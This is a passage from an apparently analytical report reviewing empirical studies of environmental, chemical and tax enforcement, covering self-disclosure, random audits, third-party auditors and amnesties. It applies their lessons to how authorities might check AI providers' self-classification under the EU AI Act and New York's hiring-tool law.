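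The study measured environmental performance by counting one-time releases of toxic chemicals, such as spills and ruptured tanks, at the facilities that had to report them. After a disclosure, the expected number of releases fell by 20% relative to the matched facilities, or by about 0.35 a year from an average of 1.7. The odds of having any such release in a year fell by 43%.

Nearly all of the improvement came from facilities that already had good records. Disclosers with no violations or enforcement actions in the disclosure year or the previous two years had 23% fewer releases than similar facilities that did not disclose. Disclosers with worse records had 7% fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap between the two groups of disclosers only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the data do not rule out a smaller benefit for those with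 worse records.

The published version, Toffel and Short (2011), found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, measured by their releases of pollutants. The result for releases is more convincing, because disclosers also received fewer inspections, and a regulator that inspects less finds fewer violations. Release figures do not come from inspections, although facilities report the figures themselves and could leave some releases out.

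Matching cannot account for differences that regulators' records do not show. A new plant manager might decide both to disclose old violations and to repair the storage tanks, in which case releases would have fallen without the Audit Policy. The researchers found no difference in the trend of releases before the disclosures, which makes this explanation less likely, but a new manager might have arrived the same year. If so, disclosure is a sign that a firm is improving, not the cause of the improvement. An inspectorate could still use disclosures to decide which sites to skip, but a legislature could not expect a new leniency programme to improve the average firm.

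In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel asked when firms that promise to police themselves keep the promise. They studied American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to keep it. Frequent inspections thus seem to support internal compliance programmes, while promises made to escape a particular penalty seem less reliable.

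### How inspectors treat firms that have confessed

A company considering disclosure also has to think about how the regulator will use the information. The EPA does not formally promise fewer inspections in return for disclosure. A former EPA lawyer told Toffel and Short that staff tended to see disclosures as a "red flag". One inspector said disclosure would make her less suspicious, but another said a firm with one mistake probably had others.

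In practice, disclosers received fewer inspections. In Toffel and Short's matched sample, the expected number of clean-air inspections fell by 17% after a disclosure. Stafford found a much larger effect for hazardous waste. The typical facility that did not disclose in 2001 had a 1.87% chance of an inspection in 2002, and disclosing would have lowered that chance to 0.04%. Averaged over all facilities, disclosure cut the probability by about four-fifths.

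Stafford's estimate of how much disclosure reduces inspections is probably too high. Facilities that expect an inspection are more likely to disclose, so a simple comparison would confuse cause and effect. To avoid this, Stafford used state laws that protect disclosers from fines, which encourage disclosure but should not affect whether an inspector visits. If states with such laws are also more lenient with industry in other ways, part of the estimated effect is due to that leniency. The estimate also relies on only 325 disclosers, and it was only marginally significant for large waste producers alone.

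The studies also differ on who benefits. Stafford found the greatest reward for facilities with poor records, whose typical chance of an inspection dropped from about 15% to less than 0.1%. Toffel and Short found 23% fewer inspections for disclosers with good records and no detectable change for the others. The studies covered different laws and used different methods, so neither result clearly overrides the other.

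The disagreement matters because firms may disclose minor violations as "red herrings" to distract inspectors from serious ones, a risk that Pfaff and Sanchirico raised. In Stafford's theoretical model, a facility on the regulator's target list can save money by polluting deliberately, but it risks an inspection. If it reports an accidental spill, the regulator may take it off the list, and it can then keep polluting with less chance of being caught. This strategy would work if poor compliers receive the largest reward, as in Stafford's data, but not if inspectors reward only firms with clean records, as Toffel and Short found.

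So few firms disclosed that even successful tricks would have had little effect on overall enforcement. The effect could be greater for a new AI authority with a handful of staff and no record of past inspections. It could not tell which companies complied well, and a confession about a minor product might be all it knew about a company.

### What one fine does to other plants

The previous evidence concerns firms that choose whether to report. The mills that Shimshack and Ward studied had to report, so the two economists could observe every recorded violation, including those that no regulator acted on, and see what happened after a fine. They used these records to estimate that one more fine cuts violations across a state by about two-thirds.

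At the average violation rate of about 2% a month, a state with 20 mills would have roughly five violations a year, and a two-thirds cut would leave fewer than two. Almost half of the mills violated their limits at least once during the nine years, so the fines affected more than a few habitual offenders.

An extra inspection had a small effect compared with an extra fine. Formal notices and administrative orders without money attached had no detectable effect. The mills already had about 1.1 inspections a year each, so this does not show what a first inspection would do in a sector that has never had any. The result for orders is relevant to the EU's exemption for high-risk systems, where most cases are likely to end with an order to correct and no fine. Other providers may take little notice of such orders. The comparison is imperfect, however, because an order that forces a provider to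 rebuild its product could hurt more than a notice to a paper mill.

The study suggests that, without a public fine, firms covered by New York's hiring law and the EU's high-risk rules lack evidence of how likely they are to be punished. Mill managers did not know how likely their regulator was to punish a violation, and they learned more about this when it fined a neighbouring mill. Only eight of the 23 regulators in the sample fined a mill for the two pollutants in those years. Firms know least about a regulator that has never issued a fine, so its first fine could change their expectations more than its tenth. This is an inference from the theory, because the two-thirds figure is the average effect of one more fine, not an estimate for the first fine under a new law.

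The effect would probably be weaker for misclassified AI systems, because the regulator has no record of them, whereas it had the mills' violations on file. Suppose an AI provider believes the authority has a 3% chance of finding its system. Even if the provider learns from a competitor's case that the authority always imposes the full fine on violations it finds, its expected fine is only 3% of that amount. A first fine would need to show that the authority can find hidden violations as well as punish them. A case against an employer that had posted nothing, or a provider that had registered nothing, would do this better than a case against a firm that had filed a faulty document.

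The fall in violations could have other explanations. A new governor who cares about rivers, for example, might bring more money for treatment plants as well as fines. Self-reported data could also exaggerate the effect if mills responded to a fine by lying instead of complying. Shimshack and Ward checked for such lying by comparing reported compliance after a fine in months with and without an inspector present, and found no significant difference.

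### When polluters know the schedule

Regulators relied on inspections to detect lying, but mills could predict them. The law required regulators to inspect each major mill at least once a year and to choose mills on neutral grounds, such as location and the time since the last inspection. A mill that had not been inspected for eleven months could expect an inspection soon.

Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) shows that air pollution can worsen when unmonitored days are predictable. Under the Clean Air Act, some official air-quality monitors run only one day in six, on a calendar that the EPA publishes in advance. Zou used satellite measurements, which also cover the other five days, and found that the air around these monitors was significantly worse on the days when they were off. Weekday traffic or quiet Sundays cannot explain the gap, because the six-day cycle moves through the days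 of the week.

The difference came from lower pollution on the monitored days, particularly during periods of high pollution, when a city was at greater risk of breaching the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the reductions. The monitors measure the air in an area, not the emissions of a single plant, so the study does not show which companies changed their behavior. The satellite data are also only a rough guide to ground-level pollution, because they are based on haze in the whole column of air above a place.

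A factory has to reduce production or run its filters harder to cut its emissions for a day, which costs money, while a software provider can change its product almost for free. A provider that knows an authority will examine its hiring tool in March can switch off applicant scoring in February and restore it in April.

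## What random checks of firms' own statements find

Unannounced examinations would stop a provider from changing its product beforehand. To learn how many providers break the law, an authority also has to select providers at random. The number of violations it already knows about depends as much on how likely it is to detect them as on what firms do. New York's department received two complaints about hiring tools in two years, which could happen with ten violators or several thousand. If an authority investigates 40 companies after complaints and finds that 30 broke the law, it still doesn't know how common violations are among companies that nobody complained about.

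An authority can estimate the share of misclassified systems at modest cost by checking a random sample. Suppose it randomly selects 100 systems whose providers claim the Article 6(3) exemption and finds that 20 are high-risk. The true share is probably between 12% and 28%, and this range is about the same whether the database holds 2,000 systems or 50,000. If the authority checks 400 systems and finds the same share, the range narrows to between 16% and 24%. Examiners' errors also affect the estimate. If they wrongly accept a third of the misclassified systems, a finding of 20% means that the true share is 30%.

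Regulators have compared firms' statements with independent checks for imported goods in Norway, factory pollution in India and chemical products across the EU. Only the Norwegian and Indian programmes used random assignment, but the EU programme's subject is the closest to self-classification of AI systems.

### Norwegian importers

Before 2007, Norway's environmental protection agency did little to enforce its rules on hazardous substances in imported goods, such as toys, electronics and construction products, unless it received a tip. It then got a customs service list of the roughly 2,000 firms that imported such goods from Asia. Because it lacked the resources to check them all and knew little about which ones obeyed the rules, it chose firms at random within groups based on their type, size and potential harm. Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*,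 used this procedure as an experiment, without the firms knowing they were part of one.

Some firms received an on-site audit, in which an official visited and filled in a form of about eight pages. Others received a self-audit, in which the firm filled in the same form and posted it back. An official at the agency then judged from each form whether the firm was breaking the rules. Because firms were assigned to the two kinds of audit at random, both groups should have had about the same number of violators.

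The agency carried out 114 on-site audits and 420 self-audits between 2008 and 2010. It found at least one violation at 54% of the firms that officials visited, but at only 30% of the firms that audited themselves. Self-audits therefore missed about 44% of the violators that visits would have found. (Telle writes that self-audits found 80% fewer, but in fact visits found 80% more.) The real shortfall could be larger, because officials also miss some violations during visits.

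Telle notes that some firms may have failed to report violations because they did not know the rules, or preferred not to know them, rather than because they lied. This could explain the contrast with the American paper mills, which seem to have reported honestly. The mills only had to compare a measurement with a limit, whereas the importers had to work out which rules applied to their goods and whether the goods contained a banned substance, in a field the agency had previously ignored. A provider classifying its AI system is in a similar position to the importers.

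The agency also tested whether threatening more inspections would be enough. It sent a randomly chosen group of firms a letter saying that it would audit more importers, listing their legal obligations and warning that it could report serious violations to the police. A few months later it audited firms from both groups and found violations at 41% of those that had received the letter and 33% of those that had not. The difference was not statistically significant and nearly disappeared once Telle allowed for the type of firm, so the letter had no detectable effect.

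The break-even formula suggests why. The agency normally answered a violation with a warning and a deadline, and punished only firms that failed to respond. With no fine for a first violation, p* is 100%, but the agency visited only about 50 of the 2,000 firms a year. Telle also concludes that firms expecting a second chance have no reason to comply before an inspector finds them, and some reason to stay ignorant of the rules. The firms may also not have read or believed the letter, and Telle had no data to distinguish these explanations. The EU's Article 80 offers most providers the same second chance, so a letter announcing more checks on exempt systems might have equally little effect.

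Actual audits did change behaviour. Officials found violations at 26% of the firms audited the year before, compared with 41% of the others. The rate was 28 percentage points lower after a visit and 12 points lower after a self-audit by compulsory questionnaire. Even the questionnaire therefore seems to have helped, although firms that had seen it before might also have learned which answers cause trouble.

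An AI authority could copy most of this design. It could send a questionnaire to one random group of providers, have examiners visit another random group to complete the same questionnaire, and use the gap to estimate how much the written answers leave out. But it would have no equivalent of the customs list, because the EU database omits providers that decided their product did not fall under a listed use. To reach them, the authority would have to build its own list, perhaps from software marketplaces and public purchasing records.

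A random check of AI systems would also need to include a random selection of deployers. An inspector can send a toy to a laboratory and get the same result whoever sells it, but whether a document-search tool is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. The provider's office may contain only brochures, while the customers who use the tool to sift applicants have the evidence.

### Auditors who work for the plants they audit

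Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly report by a private auditor. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The court that created the scheme added safeguards, such as limiting an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and letting the regulator strike off auditors who file false reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test whether these reports were true. Prices had already indicated that some auditors must have been selling readings they had never taken. Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, and plants reported paying about $480 on average, but taking and analysing the required samples at a textile plant cost about $800.

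The researchers sent independent engineers on unannounced visits, called back-checks, to measure the same pollutants at the same places soon after the auditors' visits. The auditors put 93% of plants within the limit for suspended particles, and 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Auditors were probably inventing figures that would satisfy the regulator without looking too good.

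The table compares the statements with the checks in both countries. The Gujarat figures come from plants under the ordinary audit system.

| What was measured | Share in violation according to the firm or its auditor | Share in violation according to an independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian importers with at least one violation | 30% | 54% |
| Gujarat, readings of all pollutants | about 16% | 44% |
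| Gujarat, readings of suspended particles | 7% | 59% |

A regulator would have to multiply the stated figures by 1.8 in the first row and by more than eight in the last to get the true figures. An AI authority therefore cannot apply a correction factor from another field to providers' claims and has to measure its own.

### What changed when the plants stopped choosing

A lottery put about half of the experiment's 473 plants under a new system for two years. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

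Under the ordinary system, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so better incentives improved reporting even without replacing the auditors.

The plants also polluted less than the other plants. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). Part of this gap came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Without the effect of the most extreme readings, the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14.

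Nearly all the improvement came from the plants that polluted most. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The penalties followed a similar pattern. When the regulator acted against plants that exceeded a limit by less than half, it ordered or threatened closure, or cut off their electricity, in under 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. Accurate reports made every plant more likely to be caught, but only the worst polluters were likely to face these penalties if they were.

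The new system did not persuade more plants to take part. In an average year, about 30% of the plants that appeared to need an audit submitted none, and the share was similar in both groups. Some said they were not eligible, some had closed, and some preferred to risk a penalty. The researchers suspect that the dirtiest plants were among them. The audit scheme, like New York's hiring law, gave no information about firms that placed themselves outside it.

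Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped just when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus mattered. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still misreport, and even with back-checks, plants would still look for a lenient auditor if auditors were not randomly assigned. The results cover two years, and back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

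They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. Gujarat later changed its scheme to reduce the conflict of interest, according to Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India's 2025 national rules on environmental auditors do not mention the conflicts that payment can create.

New York's employers also choose and pay the firms that audit their hiring tools, and the state auditors questioned the independence of some of those firms. The Gujarat design would fit this law fairly well. Employers could pay a fixed fee into a pool, the city could assign the auditors, and a second auditor could recalculate a sample of impact ratios from the same applicant data. This might make the audits more accurate.

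Classifications are harder to recheck because two honest experts can read the same file and disagree, and the appliedAI Institute could not settle 40% of its cases. If a second examiner overturns a lawyer's opinion that a product is exempt, the lawyer may have bent the rules for a client or may have read "preparatory task" more broadly. An authority would first need to know how often independent examiners disagree, and could then look for lawyers or consultants whose opinions differ from an examiner's in the client's favour much more often than that. It could also watch prices, since an opinion priced too low to cover the time needed to examine the product is as suspect as a $200 pollution audit.

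### Twice as many inspections

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second experiment that the same researchers ran alongside the audits. The regulator doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants and had to assign the extra visits at random. The plants' compliance rose only slightly.

The researchers think the extra visits went to the wrong plants. Random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections that officials chose. When officials chose, they visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times. In the researchers' model of the regulator's choices, inspections that officials assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

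Doubling the detection probability from 5% to 10% won't deter a firm whose break-even probability is 50%. A regulator that concentrates its visits on a few firms can raise their detection probability above break-even. In Gujarat, the extreme polluters received the heavy penalties and had the lowest break-even probability.

Random checks therefore measure violations well but are a poor way to reduce them, at least for a regulator that already has some idea where to look. The officials in Gujarat did, although the researchers judged their information on pollution to be poor and expected better monitoring to lower emissions. A new AI authority has no inspection history and may not know what a suspicious classification looks like. Its first random sample would show which kinds of product firms misclassify most often and which exemption conditions they most often misapply, so it could target later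 examinations. It should still keep some random checks, because otherwise it would find violations only where it already expects them.

### Chemicals that their makers classify

European chemicals law gives companies a task much like an AI provider's. Under the regulation on classification, labelling and packaging, a company that makes or imports a chemical substance decides for itself which hazard classes the substance falls into, such as flammable or harmful to the skin. A company that blends substances into a mixture, such as a paint or a cleaning product, classifies the mixture. The classification determines the warnings on the label, and nobody approves it beforehand.

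Manufacturers and importers must report the classifications of hazardous substances, whatever the quantity, to a public inventory run by the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), according to *The Classification and Labelling Inventory* by Ireland's Health and Safety Authority. The inventory covers about 350,000 substances and seven million classifications, according to the National Law Review, or about 20 per substance on average. ECHA says that its computers merge identical entries but that nobody checks the entries by hand.

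Unlike the EU's AI database, the inventory contains entries from many companies for the same substance. These entries can contradict one another, and contradictions point to possible errors and cost the agency nothing to find. In 2013, companies had reported different classifications for about 25% of substances, according to a presentation by ECHA (2013). The law requires companies whose entries differ to make every effort to agree on one entry.

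Some differences were legitimate, since one company's product may contain an impurity that another's does not, or may be a powder instead of a solid block. Others arose because companies had different data or interpreted the data differently, and plain mistakes were also common. The 25% figure understates disagreement because a substance with only one notifier cannot have conflicting classifications. *Classification and Labelling Inventory (C&L)*, an undated page by the German accident insurers (DGUV), describes numerous different classifications for most substances. The page may reflect a later state of the inventory or a different way of counting differences, so comparing it with the 25% figure does not show a trend.

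When firms classify the same substance differently, some of them may be wrong, but users can't tell which from the disagreement alone. The redesigned inventory helps users find the classification with the most agreement, but a majority of firms can copy the same mistake. The EU sets binding classifications only for substances of particular concern. There are about 4,400 of these, roughly one for every 80 substances in the inventory.

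### What inspectors found in paints and cleaning products

In 2018, inspectors from 28 countries jointly checked 3,391 chemical mixtures at 1,620 companies. Companies had wrongly classified 17% of the mixtures, according to ECHA's *REF-6 Project Report* (2019). In total, 44% broke the rules in some way, including through faults in labels and safety data sheets (the documents that pass hazard information to business customers).

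The 17% covers only the companies and products each country chose to check, so it is not an estimate for the whole market. If inspectors chose firms they suspected, the true rate was lower. The project also left out some of the hardest cases, such as mixtures classified from tests of similar products, and these may be misclassified more often. The figure counts errors in both directions, so it may include companies that overstated a hazard.

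Inspectors could check only mixtures that somebody had already classified as hazardous, so the project could not catch a company that had wrongly decided its cleaning fluid was harmless. New York's review had the same gap, because all 32 companies it covered had published audits.

The inspectors also judged the classification mostly from the safety data sheets. They could tell when a company had drawn the wrong conclusion from its own list of ingredients, but would seldom have noticed a false list. An examiner reading an AI provider's written assessment faces the same limit, which is a reason to test the product or question its users in at least some cases.

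For some substances, the inspectors could compare the company's classification with a binding EU one. Companies had not applied the binding classification for 9% of the substances checked, according to ECHA's press release *44 % of hazardous mixtures not compliant with classification and labelling obligations* (2019). These companies did not need to weigh any evidence, because the EU had already published the correct classification. Clear rules and official examples will therefore not prevent every misclassification of AI systems either. The nearest equivalent to a binding classification for AI is probably the ban on exempting systems that profile people, and an authority could use breaches of it to see how many providers have not read the rules.

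Required notifications are missing at a similar rate. In a later project, inspectors in 18 countries checked whether companies had reported 1,597 hazardous mixtures to the poison centres that advise doctors in emergencies, and 19% had not been reported, according to Indian Chemical News' *One in 5 hazardous mixtures not reported to Poison Centres* (2026). A poison centre cannot find these gaps from its own records, so inspectors have to start with products on the shelf and look for them in the register. An AI authority could find unregistered providers the same way, by starting with systems on the market.

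Inspectors in the 2018 project most often responded with written advice or an administrative order. Even so, the share of safety data sheets in which they found faults fell to 33%, from 52% in an earlier project. This is only weak evidence that repeated inspections work, because the projects chose companies in different ways.

### Giving reasons for a milder class

Regulation (EU) 2024/2865 revised the EU's classification law in 2024. A company that gives a substance a milder classification than the most severe one in the inventory must now state its reason. It must also update its entry within six months of deciding to change a classification, and its name appears publicly in the inventory unless it can justify keeping the name confidential.

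Even without more inspections, these changes discourage companies from choosing a lenient class. A company can no longer choose the milder class without disclosing it, and competitors that chose the stricter one can see that it did. The AI reform of 2026 reduced this disclosure by deleting the summary of grounds from the entry for exempt systems.

Contradictions are harder to spot between AI providers than between chemical companies, because two CV-screening tools may differ in ways that justify different classes, while a solvent is equally flammable whoever sells it. An authority could still group the entries by intended purpose and start with products whose close competitors have registered as high-risk. New York can make a more exact comparison, because many employers lease the same tool from the same vendor. If one employer posts an audit and another says the law does not apply, either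 they use the tool differently or one of them is wrong.

The chemicals figures give only a rough idea of how often AI providers will err. Chemical companies can make mistakes in many hazard classes, whereas the provider of an AI system in a listed use has one main question to answer. But chemical companies have numerical cut-offs and years of practice, and a chemical's hazard does not change with the customer. ECHA's enforcement forum launched another project on mixtures in June 2024, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA Prioritizes Inspection of Hazardous Mixtures' Classification, Labeling, and Packaging in Products*. If its inspectors choose companies in the same way as in 2018, their results will show whether the share of wrong classifications has changed from 17%.

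## Tax amnesties and voluntary disclosure

An authority that checks firms one at a time will never reach most of them. Tax authorities avoid this problem for wages and bank interest through third-party reporting, in which the employer or bank reports what it paid and a computer compares that figure with what the taxpayer reported. This brings the detection probability, p, close to 100% without inspection visits. For income that nobody else reports, tax authorities have often tried leniency instead, through amnesties and other voluntary disclosure programmes.

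### Income that somebody else reports

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, ran an experiment with the Danish tax authority on a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and left the rest unaudited. Auditors found that taxpayers had hidden about 0.3% of the income that third parties reported, but roughly 40% of the income that only the taxpayer reported. Because third parties report most Danish income, overall evasion was about 2%.

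Danes therefore look very honest in the national figures mainly because they have few chances to cheat. But Langenmayr (2015), in *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes*, notes that fewer than 40% of Danes with self-reported income evaded tax on it. The rest reported truthfully although they could probably have got away with lying.

The next year the authority sent letters to randomly chosen employees, telling some that it would certainly audit them and others that it would audit half of their group. The letters raised self-reported income, and the threat of a certain audit had the larger effect. Neither letter changed the income that third parties reported, because the chance of detection was already close to 100% there.

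The Norwegian agency's letter to importers had no detectable effect. It gave no figure for the risk of an audit, and the agency usually issued a warning for a first violation. The Danish letters stated the odds of an audit, and taxpayers caught by auditors had to pay. These differences could plausibly explain the different results, but importers and employees also differ in many other ways.

Third parties also have information about AI systems. The vendor of a hiring tool, for example, has a list of the employers that lease it. If New York required vendors to file these lists, its department could compare them with the audits that employers have posted. The lists would show whether an employer uses such a tool, but not how much weight it gives the score.

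### Amnesties on their own

Alm and Beck (1993), in *Tax Amnesties and Compliance in the Long Run*, used Colorado's tax revenue over time to study the state's 1985 amnesty. They concluded that a typical amnesty is unlikely to raise significant new revenue or to damage ordinary compliance. A small effect in either direction would be hard to detect because one state's revenue changes for many reasons.

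The condition for coming forward explains why revenue hardly moved, since an amnesty on its own leaves p where it was.

Le Borgne and Baer (2008) found in *Tax Amnesties*, a review for the International Monetary Fund, that the costs of amnesties often exceed their benefits. They judged that successful amnesties are the exception, and that the most successful rely on a tax administration that is getting better at enforcement.

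An amnesty can also weaken compliance if people expect another one. Suppose a taxpayer owes $10,000 and would pay $30,000, including the penalty, if the authority found out. With a 40% chance of detection, hiding the income costs $12,000 on average, so the taxpayer pays. Now suppose they expect, with 50% probability, that the government will soon let people settle old debts for half the tax owed. Waiting then costs $5,000 if the amnesty comes and $12,000 on average if it doesn't, or $8,500 overall. The taxpayer now does better by waiting, although neither the penalty nor the detection probability has changed.

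In *Tax Amnesties and Tax Revenues*, Alm and Beck (1990) found in theory that taxpayers comply less when they expect a future amnesty with lax enforcement, but considered the overall effect on revenue uncertain. Some governments have given taxpayers good reason to wait for an amnesty. According to Austaxpolicy, a tax-policy site, Indonesia announced amnesties in 1964, 1984 and 2008 before offering its most generous one, which charged 5% or less on assets that people brought home. Langenmayr's survey of rich countries lists similar offers around 2009, such as Portugal's charge of 5% of the disclosed assets.

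The danger seems smaller when the government announces tougher enforcement at the same time. In *Amazing Grace*, Alm, McKee and Beck (1990) tested this in a laboratory and found that participants reported more after an amnesty combined with stricter enforcement than after stricter enforcement alone. The amnesty may have helped by letting people start afresh before the new rules applied. However, laboratory participants play for small sums and do not face prison.

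### Swiss banks and the American offer of 2009

Until 2008, Americans could hide money in Swiss banks with little risk, because Swiss law forbade the banks to tell anyone. Within about a year, the United States government made this much riskier and offered people a way to disclose their accounts voluntarily. *Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, 2020) uses confidential tax records to study how people responded.

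The change began when Bradley Birkenfeld, a former employee of the bank UBS, revealed that its staff were helping Americans evade tax. In July 2008 a judge allowed the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to demand information on UBS's American customers without first naming them. UBS paid $780 million to settle the criminal case in February 2009, and the Swiss government later agreed that the bank would hand over the names of 4,450 of the 52,000 customers the IRS had asked about. Nobody disclosed how the two governments chose the names, so any customer might have been on the list.

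Governments also acted against bank secrecy more broadly. In April 2009 the G20 countries threatened sanctions against tax havens that refused to cooperate, and the United States signed agreements with six of them between 2008 and 2010. These agreements were weak because the IRS could request information only about a named person it already suspected. A much stronger law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, was before Congress by October 2009 and passed in March 2010. From 2015, it pressed foreign banks to report every American customer's account, a form of third-party reporting like Denmark's.

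The IRS opened its Offshore Voluntary Disclosure Program in March 2009 and closed it in October. A taxpayer who entered had to:

- file correct returns for the past six years and pay the missing tax with interest
- pay a penalty of 20% of that tax
- pay a further penalty of 20% of the value of the hidden assets
- give details of the accounts and of the institutions and people who had helped

In return for voluntary disclosure, the taxpayer escaped criminal prosecution and the usual penalty for deliberately not reporting a foreign account. That penalty was $100,000 or half the balance, whichever was greater, and the IRS could charge it for each violation. Taxpayers already under investigation were not eligible.

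Taxpayers whose foreign accounts total more than $10,000 must also file a yearly report, separate from the tax return. A taxpayer could therefore file the report for the first time, declare the income from then on, and say nothing about past years. Johannesen and colleagues call this a quiet disclosure. It cost only the tax on future income, but it gave no protection if the IRS examined earlier years.

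Suppose the owner of a $1 million account should have paid $15,000 in tax on it each year. The programme would cost the owner $308,000 before interest, made up of $90,000 in back tax, an $18,000 penalty on that tax and a $200,000 penalty on the account. If the owner disclosed quietly and the IRS later found out, the bill would be at least $608,000, assuming the IRS charged the ordinary account penalty for one year. On money alone, the programme was the better choice only if the chance of discovery exceeded about 51%. That threshold falls to 28% if the IRS would charge the penalty for two years, and fear of prison would lower it further.

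### Who disclosed, and how

From 2005 to 2008, about 40,000 people living in the United States reported a foreign account for the first time each year. In 2009, about 90,000 did, counting everyone who entered the government's offshore voluntary disclosure programme. Johannesen and colleagues attribute the extra 50,000 to the new enforcement, and estimate that their accounts held about $100 billion. Only about 15,000 of them had used the programme, and the other 35,000 or so had reported their accounts without entering it.

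The estimate assumes that 2009 would otherwise have looked like 2008. Some of the 50,000 had probably always paid their tax and learned from the publicity that they also had to file a report. The pattern of accounts suggests that many others had been evading tax. Among US residents, first reports rose by 200% for people with accounts in tax havens and by 65% for the rest. Americans living abroad, who have an ordinary reason to hold a foreign account, hardly changed their behaviour.

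Quiet disclosers also declared more income. Johannesen and colleagues found that reported interest, dividends and capital gains rose by about 112% for programme participants in the year after disclosure, and by 63% for the other first-time filers, after adjusting for trends among people who had reported their accounts all along. Most of the extra interest and dividends did not appear in American banks' reports, so that income almost certainly came from abroad. Wages and business income did not jump.

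Taxpayers at greater risk of being caught or prosecuted were more likely to choose the programme over quiet disclosure. About 45% of programme participants disclosed a Swiss account, compared with less than 10% of quiet disclosers. About 10% of quiet disclosers, but almost no participants, disclosed an account in the Cayman Islands, where the government had taken no action comparable to its action on Swiss accounts. Participants also had larger accounts, which a prosecutor would be more likely to pursue.

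The number of first reports of Cayman accounts rose from about 300 in 2008 to 4,500 in 2009. This looks like general deterrence. A case against one Swiss bank apparently frightened customers of banks elsewhere enough to stop hiding their accounts, though not enough to confess to having hidden them.

The IRS counted $3.4 billion in back taxes and penalties from the 2009 programme, and $6.5 billion by 2014 from the 2009, 2011 and 2012 programmes together. These totals exclude the quiet disclosers, who brought in most of the continuing gain. Johannesen and colleagues estimate that the enforcement effort as a whole raised reported income by $2 billion to $4 billion a year, and tax by $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion a year. An authority that judges a disclosure programme by its applications could therefore badly underestimate the effect of its enforcement, because a firm can start to comply without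 applying.

Americans disclosed about $100 billion of the roughly $1 trillion they held offshore at the time, so about nine-tenths stayed hidden. Other evaders kept quiet, moved their money to havens that did not cooperate, or put another anonymous company between themselves and the account.

Later versions of the programme raised the standard penalty on the account to 27.5%, with easier terms for small or innocent cases. From August 2014 the IRS charged 50% if the account was at a bank already publicly under investigation. About 18,000 people entered in 2011, but only about 600 did in 2017, and the IRS closed the programme the following year. By then foreign banks were reporting their American customers, so the IRS could more easily find hidden accounts that their owners had not disclosed.

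### Whether the offer encouraged evasion

Langenmayr concludes that the same American programme increased evasion. Her model depends on people not knowing in advance how likely detection will be, for example because a bank employee might leak a list of customers. Without a disclosure programme, taxpayers have to decide whether to evade based on the average risk, but with one they can evade first and confess if they learn that detection has become likely.

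The same reasoning applies to a provider deciding how to classify its AI system. Suppose compliance costs €100,000, and a provider caught misclassifying must pay that plus a €900,000 fine. The detection probability is equally likely to turn out to be 5% or 25%. The average is 15%, so misclassifying would cost €150,000 on average and the provider complies. If the authority promises a full pardon to anyone who comes forward, the provider can misclassify and wait to learn the probability. At 5%, it stays silent at an expected cost of €50,000. At 25%, it confesses and pays only the €100,000 it owed anyway. Misclassifying now costs €75,000 on average, so the provider tries it.

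A modest fine for those who confess would fix this. With a reduced fine of €60,000, misclassifying would cost €105,000 on average, so the provider would comply from the start. A provider that had misclassified by mistake would still come forward once the risk reached 25%, because it would pay €160,000 instead of an expected €250,000. In this example, any reduced fine between €50,000 and €150,000 would encourage confession without making deliberate misclassification worthwhile. *Do tax evaders really blow the whistle on themselves?* (Langenmayr, World Economic Forum, 2015) similarly advises governments to consider higher fines for disclosure when they expect detection to keep improving.

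To test the theory, Langenmayr compared Americans' deposits in offshore banking centres with those of residents of other countries, weighted to resemble the United States before 2009. American deposits rose relative to this group once the programme began, and she interprets the increase as new evasion.

This seems to conflict with the $100 billion that Americans disclosed in the same year, but both findings can be true. Some people may have opened hidden accounts because they could now disclose them later, while others disclosed the accounts they already had. Deposits are also an indirect measure of evasion, since they include money on which the owner pays tax. Someone making a quiet disclosure could declare the money and leave it where it was. If bank statistics record deposits by their formal owner, a discloser who also closed the Panamanian shell company that held the account would turn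 a Panamanian deposit into an American one without any new evasion. The programme also arrived alongside the UBS case and the treaties, so neither study can isolate its effect. The disclosure figures are the firmer evidence, since they come from individual people's tax records.

In Langenmayr's model, voluntary disclosure programmes increase evasion but still raise revenue after administrative costs, because evaders can document their own affairs more cheaply than an investigator can. Without this saving, the best policy would be to set the disclosure fine so high that nobody used the programme.

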